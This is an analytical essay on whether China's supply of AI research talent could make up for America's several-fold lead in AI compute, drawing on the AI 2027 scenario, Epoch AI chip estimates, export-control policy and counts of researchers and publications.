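# Could a Chinese skill advantage offset America's compute lead in an AI research race?

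## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The United States and China both have well-funded laboratories at the frontier of AI, but the United States has several times as much computing power. Since 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which helps maintain the gap. China awards more doctorates in science and engineering than any other country, and some commentators think its researchers' skill could make up for its shortage of chips.

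AI systems already do part of AI research. The claim matters most if they come to do most of it, because a country with slightly better AIs could then use them to build much better ones, and a small early advantage in chips or people might decide the race.

### How research can stand in for chips

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Laboratories use it to train models, run them for users and test research ideas. The compute used to test ideas is called experiment compute. A laboratory can improve its AI by using more compute or by finding methods that raise its algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute.

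Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, gives an example in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Suppose a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the same result to $5 million. Amodei writes that frontier laboratories regularly find efficiency improvements. Most raise efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, and occasionally one raises it by a factor of ten. He guessed that together they were cutting the cost of a given capability by about three quarters each year.

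The claim depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with a fifth of its rival's chips would match that rival if its methods got five times as much out of each chip. The harder question is whether better researchers could find and keep a fivefold advantage.

"Better researchers" is also ambiguous, because a skill advantage can mean more researchers, more able ones, or both, and these may not be worth the same. People in this debate pay particular attention to research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and draw the right lessons from them. A team with good taste still has to run experiments, but it wastes fewer of them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how far people can replace chips in general. Extra researchers are almost useless without extra compute if σ is near 0, but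 they can easily replace it if σ is above 1.

### Research that speeds itself up

The present form of the argument goes back to AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. Its central quantity is the "progress multiplier", which measures how much a company's AIs speed up its algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company achieves in one week what would otherwise have taken a week and a half. The multiplier covers the whole research cycle, including the time that experiments take to run, but it applies only to algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more compute.

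Compounding starts when the company uses its faster research to build a better model, then uses that model for research. If progress kept accelerating this way with a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Whether the acceleration could continue depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. The usual measure is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress can accelerate by itself.

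Even in the scenario, the speedup has limits. With a multiplier of 100, a training cost that used to halve every year would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it reached a plateau. A rival three months behind would miss that entire burst and then find the leader's algorithms barely improving. A short lag could therefore matter enormously for a while and much less afterwards.

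### China in *AI 2027*

The scenario follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. In its version of mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, from a mix of smuggled, older and home-made chips, and DeepCent is about six months behind. This gap is its lag, the time between one country's best model reaching a level of capability and the other country's best model matching it.

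In a note on that figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They judged the true gap to be wider, because OpenAI had probably had something as good as R1 in-house for some time before it released o1.

In the scenario, the Chinese leadership then nationalises AI research. The best researchers join a single collective under DeepCent, where they share insights, data and chips, and more than 80% of China's new AI chips go to one site. Even with this help, China falls behind on algorithms because of its "weaker models". AIs are doing a large share of the research by this point, so the country with the better AIs has, in effect, the better research staff.

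In AI 2027, China tries to catch up by stealing an American model. In February 2027 its spies take the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of Agent-2, an AI that has tripled the pace of algorithmic work at the American company OpenBrain. The theft helps, but OpenBrain still has twice the compute of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, whose mix of chips is harder to connect and program. When OpenBrain later has to choose between slowing down and racing on, China is a few months behind. Even in the ending where the Americans slow down, China finishes with the less capable superintelligence and accepts a deal.

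Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at engineering, but its research taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Taste stays hard to train even after AIs have taken over coding, because feedback is slow and data is scarce. A critic who puts talent first could argue that people with excellent taste are very valuable as long as taste is hard to train, and that China might have more of them.

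### The reply in "Why America Wins"

Many readers thought that the scenario underestimated China, and some complained that it ignored human talent. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up later in 2025, responds to these criticisms. Its main argument is about chips. It estimates American compute at five times China's, and predicts that the leading American project would keep a modest lead over a Chinese one even if China pooled most of its chips and the Americans did not. It then makes three arguments about talent.

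AI laboratories learn from each other by reading papers and the documents that accompany new models, using rivals' AIs, and hiring away their staff. The AI Futures Project credits these leaks, or spillovers, with keeping the leading American and Chinese companies no more than about a year apart. Governments could tighten security, but many researchers would quit if they were confined to a military base without telephones. If the project is right about spillovers, American laboratories would soon learn of a brilliant Chinese idea and could apply it on more chips. American ideas would also reach China, so leaks limit either country's lead in algorithms.

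They next argued that any gap in algorithms probably favours the United States. They relied largely on DeepSeek, but handled the evidence clumsily. The post compared the $6 million cost of DeepSeek's training with a later estimate of $1.6 billion, although the first figure covers a training run and the second is closer to the company's capital spending. After a reader objected in the comments at the AI Futures Project, Dean conceded that the wording had conflated the two. He also thought it plausible that DeepSeek had led for a while in training efficiency among models of its size, though not for more than six months. "Probably ahead" is therefore little more than a reasonable guess about the American position.

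The most important argument is that compute limits what talent can do. China has four times America's population and graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, but America recruits from the whole world, and the AI Futures Project was unsure which country has more talent. For the sake of argument, it assumed that China leads by a factor of two to four. In the project's own model of AI-driven research, a research staff a thousand times larger, with every member as productive as the best living researchers, speeds up progress by a factor of only 25. By comparison, the project wrote, a factor of two to four "barely even registers". The project added that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, but this is weaker support because a company also buys compute to serve its customers.

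The 25-fold figure comes from a model, not from observation, and it mainly concerns the number of researchers. A larger staff has to wait for the same chips, whereas a staff with better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so limited chips may not constrain both equally. The concession of "2–4x" may therefore be generous about headcount but still leave open the more interesting claim, that better researchers could offset a compute lead.

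Commenters also questioned the American side of the comparison. Several thought immigration policy was already putting off foreign researchers, and Dean found it plausible that some would hesitate to come. Another asked what would happen if American companies spent more of their compute on serving customers, leaving less for research.

The authors' view depends heavily on timing, which has little to do with talent. If the intelligence explosion comes only in the 2030s, they agree that China will be in a strong position, because it has plenty of energy and by then may be making advanced chips in quantity. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is later than in the scenario, but still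 early enough, in their view, to favour America.

### Who puts compute first, and who puts talent first

Amodei had argued much of the compute case before the scenario appeared. He called DeepSeek's staff "very talented engineers", and judged that their model performed close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less. He denied that this changed the contest, because American laboratories would soon adopt any efficiency gains and use them to train still better models. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026–2027.

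Amodei expected that if China could not get those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. If China could get the chips, he expected the two countries to have comparable AI. He thought Chinese talent would matter in that case, because China could direct more people, capital and focus to military uses and might take a commanding lead. Participants in *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that China could steal the first such AI models, though it might lack the compute to run them at a competitive scale.

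His company, Anthropic, restated the case in May 2026 in *2028*, which describes two futures. In one, Washington tightens its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028; in the other, it doesn't and China is nearly level. Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese laboratories "world-class" and says it partly explains why they are close to the frontier. The other reasons it gives are chips obtained by getting around the controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

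Anthropic also describes better algorithms as a multiplier of compute, "not a substitute for it". Taken literally, this proves little, because a large enough multiplier would offset a shortage of chips. The stronger argument is that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which require compute, so the side with more chips should also discover more. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for the controls, which is a reason to check its reasoning closely.

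Scott Alexander reached a similar view in November 2025. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he estimated that a tenfold American lead in compute was worth one to two years, and he saw no strong evidence that Chinese models use compute more efficiently. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his view is hardly independent.

On the other side, Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, a 2026 commentary, argues that the cultural and educational conditions that produce technical talent are more central to the competition than chips or subsidies. Its main example is DeepSeek, whose team was educated in Chinese schools and universities. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) credits China's progress to talent and steady research funding. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US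 export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues instead that scarcity pushes Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently, so the controls may speed China up.

ARI's *The Weakest Link* takes a middle position. It counts talent, data and energy as Chinese strengths but argues that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input. On that view, talent is essential but cannot make up for missing chips.

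Direct statements of the talent case by Chinese researchers or officials are hard to find. The Chinese executives whom Anthropic cites mostly complain about compute, and one called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". But Anthropic chose which executives to cite, and companies that want to buy chips have good reason to stress how badly they need them.

### Staying close, drawing level, getting ahead for good

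People on both sides often argue past each other because "making up the difference" can mean three things.

The claim can mean that skill keeps China close to America. Hardly anyone disputes that China is close. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, put China's best models "several months or more" behind. People disagree about how much of China's progress is due to its researchers' skill and how much came from smuggled chips, distillation and leaked ideas.

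The claim can mean that skill brings China level with America. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, with the United States still well ahead in total compute. A year later, Chan testified that America still had a clear lead across a wide range of benchmarks. Even if the models matched on benchmarks, the country with more chips would have an advantage, because it could run more copies of an equally good model and use them for research.

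The most ambitious version of the claim is that skill would put China ahead permanently. Chinese researchers would have to overcome the compute gap and then keep their discoveries from leaking. Leaks help whichever country is behind, so the spillovers that keep China close today would help the United States if China took the lead, and the United States would have more chips to use on the borrowed ideas. It is also uncertain whether any lead in AI lasts. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says that parts of Washington's thinking need a closer look, including the belief that the first country across the line wins a permanent advantage. If that belief is wrong, neither country could secure a permanent lead through chips or talent.

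## How large is the American compute lead?

The fivefold lead in *Why America Wins* is based on chip counts for 2024. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, and expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027. Scott Alexander's tenfold figure on Astral Codex Ten compared the two countries' total processing power.

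Both figures are now out of date, and newer data still don't give a single ratio because analysts count different things. Some count the chips inside a country, some count the chips its companies own, and some count the chips its companies can use, including those they rent abroad. The chips that companies can use matter most for a research race, but they are also the hardest to count.

### Chips in a country, chips its companies own, chips they can use

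The best figures on where AI compute is located come from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to the October 2026 update of its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one.

The 75% and 72% estimates use different methods, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a small American decline. The American share has been rising by Epoch's method. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays the same data, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period but less than 10% of the computing power, because its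 chips are weaker on average.

However, a machine's location is a poor guide to who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that companies can use many of these machines remotely through cloud services. A chip in Malaysia that is used to train a Chinese model counts towards neither the United States nor China on Epoch's map.

Ownership data show a similar lead. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The China figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database cover chips sold to companies based there and exclude smuggled ones. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites this database for a Chinese share of about 11%, measured in electrical power. Measuring by power somewhat overstates China's share of compute, because Chinese-made chips do less computing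 per watt.

Smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Analysts usually measure them in H100-equivalents, after a data-centre chip from Nvidia, the leading American designer. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the median, China would have had about 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, or a tenth of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide.

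Adding rented chips raises the Chinese total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity and arrived at 2.7 million. Another ChinaTalk writer then estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. That writer says the second figure involves a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

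By October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, put the total at 4.6 million, of which 1 million was rented. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report, reports on the study. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up a fifth of China's supply. It put the rented clusters big enough for advanced training at the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s. If those clusters contain nearly all the rented chips, the national total is about 6 million. The estimates have risen since spring partly because they use new models, so the rise is not all growth in supply.

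| Date | What the estimate counts | China, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, smuggled ones included (Epoch AI) | about 2 million |
| Spring 2026 | Owned, smuggled and rented chips (ChinaTalk) | 2.7 million |
| October 2026 | Owned, smuggled and rented chips (Institute for Progress, in ServerNews) | 4.6 million |
| November 2026 | Owned, smuggled and rented chips (ChinaTalk) | about 6 million, by implication |

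80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a much larger ratio, with the United States having roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. ServerNews reports the same number, but for compute used to train AI. It can't be the ratio of the two national totals. Sixteen times China's 4.6 million is about 74 million, while the whole world had between 40 and 50 million in October 2026 if its stock kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025. The United States may have a sixteenfold lead in training compute, but it is hard to give the figure much weight without knowing how the Institute for Progress defined that category.

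Official statistics are of limited help. Chinese authorities reported 788 exaflops of AI computing power by June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, and an H100 performs about a thousandth of that at the same precision, so the Chinese figure equals about 800,000 H100s. The ministry responsible published a newer total in April 2026. *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, 2026) compares that total with China's entry in a public ranking of supercomputers, but notes that the two are not directly comparable. The US government publishes no national total. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the count of verified Chinese systems as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

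The best-supported estimate is that the United States as a whole has seven or eight times as much compute as China. That ratio is larger than the AI Futures Project assumed and a little smaller than Alexander's tenfold. A modest error in the smuggling or rental estimates would change it, but not enough to bring the countries close to parity.

### From national totals to single laboratories

No laboratory can use all of its country's chips. They are spread across competing AI companies, cloud customers and older uses such as ranking videos and choosing which advertisements to show.

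In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. Its forecast supposed that China would gather two thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total, into one national project, while American compute stayed divided among companies and the largest share held by any one of them was 15–20%. The leading American company would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, compared with America's fivefold national advantage. Better researchers might plausibly overcome that smaller lead.

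In the United States, compute is concentrating without any government plan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The ranges are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, which could have had from 1 million to 2.5 million.

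Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together had under half. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling each year while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% and these growth rates held, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch offers this as an illustration and doubts that the leading laboratories' compute can keep growing so fast. Still, the market is already moving chips towards the companies with the most revenue. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that Elon Musk's xAI had built for its own models.

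China shows little sign of the pooling that the forecast assumed. Its compute remains divided among technology giants such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, smaller model developers such as DeepSeek, and Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer. Even Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. A secret state project could exist, but it would need a great many chips, and the largest known sites don't look like the beginnings of one.

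Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the biggest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates Horinger's compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 by early 2028. The site uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice what OpenAI's fleet uses, so some of China's plentiful electricity goes towards making up for less efficient chips.

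The larger Chinese clusters are abroad. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with probable Chinese tenants. Although this compute is concentrated, it is poorly suited to a Chinese national project because foreign companies own the buildings and American rules govern the supply of chips.

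Epoch expected OpenAI's compute to quadruple again in 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. If China pooled two thirds of the 4.6 million that the Institute for Progress estimated, the project would have about 3.1 million, and OpenAI would have 2.3 times as much. If five Chinese companies instead split the whole 4.6 million equally, leaving nothing for cloud customers or recommendation systems, each would have about 920,000, and OpenAI would have more than seven times as much as any of them.

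Both results are rough, because they mix a Chinese estimate for October with an American projection for December, and no real company has exactly a fifth of China's compute. But they show that the compute gap Chinese researchers would have to make up depends heavily on whether their government pools the chips quickly and well. The gap would be a little over twofold if it did, and closer to the national ratio if it didn't.

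### Training, experiments and users

A laboratory's total compute also overstates what its researchers can use, because some of it goes to serving users (inference) and some to final training runs. The rest is experiment compute, which most directly affects whether good researchers can be productive.

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimates that the company used about half its compute for inference in 2025 and half for research and training. Research and training had a larger share in 2024, when most of that compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch sees the same pattern at other laboratories. If the pattern held at OpenAI in 2025, the company ended the year with at least 430,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, more than five times the total compute at Horinger.

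Growing demand from users therefore takes a larger share of American compute, as a commenter on *Why America Wins* had suggested it might, but it hasn't yet reduced the amount left for research. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2024. A year later, it had more than twice that many, 870,000, for research and training alone, which was half of its new total.

Comparable accounts for Chinese laboratories are lacking, so the best evidence is what their engineers report. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American compute might be 10 to 100 times larger than China's. He added that OpenAI and others put a great deal of their compute into research for the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute to deliver existing products.

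The upper end of Lin's range is far above any careful estimate of national totals. It is more believable as a description of what a team like his had for research. The equal split above gives a sevenfold gap. If OpenAI keeps half of its compute for research and training and a Chinese company keeps a fifth, the gap in research and training compute is about eighteenfold. The fifth is only an illustration, chosen to fit Lin's "most". Lin, like the executives Anthropic cites, also had a reason to stress scarcity.

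Some facts suggest the opposite. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download and run on their own chips. The developer then runs less inference itself, but it also gives up revenue. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Weak sales leave them with fewer customers to serve but less money to rent chips, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

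Cluster size matters too, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working closely together. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for this. The 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents are a third of the Chinese compute in clusters that large, so the total is about 3.6 million. Smaller clusters can still serve users and run modest experiments, so scattered chips hurt Chinese training more than Chinese research. The rented chips in large clusters are shared among several companies and together only equal what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

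### Where China gets its chips

China's compute supply depends heavily on American decisions. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese compute to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. ServerNews reports that about 65% of it would come from chips designed in the United States. Chinese companies can buy such chips under licence, smuggle them or rent them abroad.

Legal chip purchases could change the balance fastest. Since January 2026, Washington has been willing to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. Exporters must show that the sales don't come at the expense of American buyers, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States. According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's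 AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so 3 million would add nearly two thirds to the October estimate of China's total.

Sales on that scale have met resistance. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A House of Representatives disclosure on 19 November 2026 revealed that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, had returned every application without acting on it. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies rent, according to ChinaTalk.

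Smuggling continues through third countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the difference as a sign of smuggling. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but criminal cases support her interpretation. In one cited by Anthropic, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

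Huawei can't yet fill the gap. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it couldn't get foreign memory. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use in 2026. Epoch AI expects that gap to fall to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times to nine. So even with more memory, Huawei would be at a growing disadvantage in the chips themselves. Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in those chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which is more than 40% of the October estimate for all of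 China.

Software is a further disadvantage for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. So an H100-equivalent made in China is probably less useful to a research team than an actual H100. Huawei now promises its next training chip for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

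Rented compute was the largest gap in the controls until November 2026, because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. On 16 November the Bureau issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, and it doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, where Chinese companies could still rent compute.

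ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay the growth of China's frontier compute. For every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops, the delay at the end of 2028 would be a little more than a month. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute. The delay in the quality of Chinese models would probably be shorter, since distillation and stolen models can make up some of the difference.

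The estimate also assumes that the controls are enforced, which ChinaTalk itself considers uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, says the United States could use the controls as bargaining chips with Beijing or enforce them firmly, but that a course between the two is more likely.

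## Does China have a skill advantage in AI research?

The AI Futures Project granted China a talent lead of two to four times for the sake of argument. That figure is hard to check because "skill" covers several things that don't have to go together. A country could have more researchers, better researchers on average, a few people with outstanding research taste, or engineers who are unusually good at getting work out of each chip. The data on the number of researchers are usable, but the data on taste and engineering are much worse, and those skills matter more if people are to make up for a shortage of chips.

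### How many researchers

People who think China has a talent lead often point to its universities. The AI Futures Project credited Chinese universities with twice as many science and engineering PhDs as American ones. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) gives a much smaller lead of 18%, with 53,000 doctorates in China and 45,000 in the United States in 2022. Both totals include biologists and psychologists, so they are only a rough guide to how many people could work on AI.

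Counts of AI researchers differ even on which country has more. Digital Science, a company that runs a large research database, studied AI publications from 2000 to 2024 (*New report shows China dominates in AI research*, 2025). It counted 30,000 AI researchers in China, 20,000 in the European Union and 10,000 in the United States, according to Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off*.

A threefold lead would fall in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. But The Economist, using the same company's data, reported in March 2026 that 47% of China's researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. If the American share is also about 30%, leaving out students reduces a threefold lead to about 2.3-fold.

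Zhang (2025) instead counts more than 63,000 AI researchers in the United States and about 52,000 in China. The two counts must use different definitions of an AI researcher, because Zhang's has six times as many in the United States as the first but less than twice as many in China. Depending on the definition, China could have three times as many AI researchers as the United States or slightly fewer.

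Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely used annual survey of the field, describes the United States as home to more AI talent than any other country, with about 220,000 authors and inventors. However, the dataset behind that statement leaves out China, so it can't be used to compare the two countries.

### How good they are on average

Counting the people who publish at a selective conference gets closer to measuring quality. Analysts usually choose NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, which accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, looked up where a sample of NeurIPS authors had taken their first degrees and where they worked, once for the 2019 conference and again for 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 randomly chosen papers from 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors. The table combines its results with the earlier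 figures, as given by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| NeurIPS | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | nearly half | not given | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |

In 2019 Chinese organisations employed about a fifth as many of these researchers as American organisations did. By 2025 they employed 16% more than American organisations. Tsinghua University in Beijing had educated 4% of the 2025 authors as undergraduates, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American institution.

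The Economist points out that NeurIPS may not represent the field. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies are more open about their models, whereas much of America's best talent works in secretive laboratories. Stanford HAI's figures suggest the problem is serious. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025 and universities produced one, but companies contributed only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. A conference sample therefore consists mostly of people who don't build frontier models.

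The NeurIPS figures also count only the people in each country who clear a high bar. Until the total number of researchers in each country is settled, nobody can say which country's researchers are better on average. If China has three times as many AI researchers as America but only 16% more NeurIPS authors, a Chinese researcher is less than half as likely as an American one to clear the bar. If Zhang's count is right and China has slightly fewer researchers, a Chinese researcher is about 40% more likely to clear it.

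Paper counts are also weak evidence of a Chinese skill advantage, because China's lead shrinks as the measure gets more selective and disappears among the most-cited papers. In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, China published 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States, and Chinese papers received 1.6 times as many citations. Among the 100 most-cited papers, 41 had Chinese authors and 46 had American ones. The figures in 2021 were 33 and 64, so China is catching up there too. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both, and 39% of the papers in the database have no identified country.

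Patents are even more lopsided. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12%, but American patents account for 52% of the citations that later AI patents make to earlier ones, and Chinese patents for 30%. Part of that contrast arises because American patents have had longer to collect citations. The citation figures cover patents granted since 2010, and America's share of grants was much larger in the middle of that period. Patents also don't show whether their owners could train a frontier model.

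### The best few

No public dataset measures research taste. Outsiders can see the experiments a laboratory publishes, but not the bad ideas it rejected. The closest substitutes are prizes, citations and papers in the top tier of a conference.

On these measures, Chinese researchers have risen fast from a low base. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about a quarter of the strong work at NeurIPS 2018 but only about 9% of the most elite work. According to later MacroPolo figures reported by MIT Technology Review (2024), China was the country of origin of about a tenth of elite researchers in 2019 and 26% in 2022, just behind the United States with 28%. These figures count researchers by where they come from, and many of the Chinese researchers worked in America.

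More of the best work now comes from inside China. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, argues that until a few years ago Chinese universities mostly adapted American ideas. The influential papers from China, such as the 2016 ResNet paper on image recognition, came from Microsoft's laboratory there. In 2024, a team from Peking University and ByteDance won a best paper award at the NeurIPS conference. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at the 2025 conference. These prizes are too few to establish a Chinese lead, but they make it hard to argue that China only produces competent imitators.

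The most detailed evidence about a single laboratory comes from the Hoover Institution, which traced the careers and citations of 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Thirty-one of them appear on all seven. Between April 2025 and June 2026, this core group's median citation count rose from about 700 to 1,200, and the median for all 356 rose from 249 to 681.

The increase partly reflects DeepSeek's success, since the papers that made the company famous count towards their authors' citations, so it doesn't show that skill improved. A comparison in the study's first edition may be more informative. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's core team was evenly strong, while OpenAI's stood out for a few very highly cited individuals. If a few people with exceptional research taste decide which experiments a laboratory runs, a team like OpenAI's might be stronger than its average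 citations suggest. But older and fashionable work tends to be cited more, so citations are weak evidence of who has taste now.

Some Chinese researchers doubt the originality of Chinese AI research. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said at a January 2026 conference in Beijing that once someone has made a discovery, Chinese teams can reproduce it quickly and often improve on parts of it. He thought too few people in China were willing to take risks on new approaches that nobody has yet shown to work.

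Yao has worked in both countries, so his opinion is useful, but it is still an impression. If he is right, Chinese researchers might be more cautious because of their training or how their employers reward them. They might also be cautious because they have few chips, since a laboratory that can run only a few large experiments has good reason to choose ones that will probably work. If chips are the reason, the compute gap would be limiting what talented Chinese researchers achieve, and better researchers alone wouldn't fix the problem.

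### Getting more from each chip

Engineering skill is hard to measure from public data. Degrees and citations don't show who can keep thousands of chips busy at once or rewrite a training program for an unfamiliar, poorly documented chip. The natural evidence is what laboratories build with the chips they have, but that also depends on everything else that goes into a model.

There is a reasonable argument that Chinese engineers should be better at using compute efficiently, because they have had to practice it. They have spent years working with weaker chips and with fleets that mix different kinds of chips, and a saving that an American company might not bother to pursue could decide whether a Chinese company can train its model at all.

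The same argument applies to Americans, who can practise on larger experiments. Some problems appear only when a model or cluster gets very large, and engineers who have never had access to one that large can't learn to solve them first-hand. So each country's engineers may be better at the work their chip supply requires.

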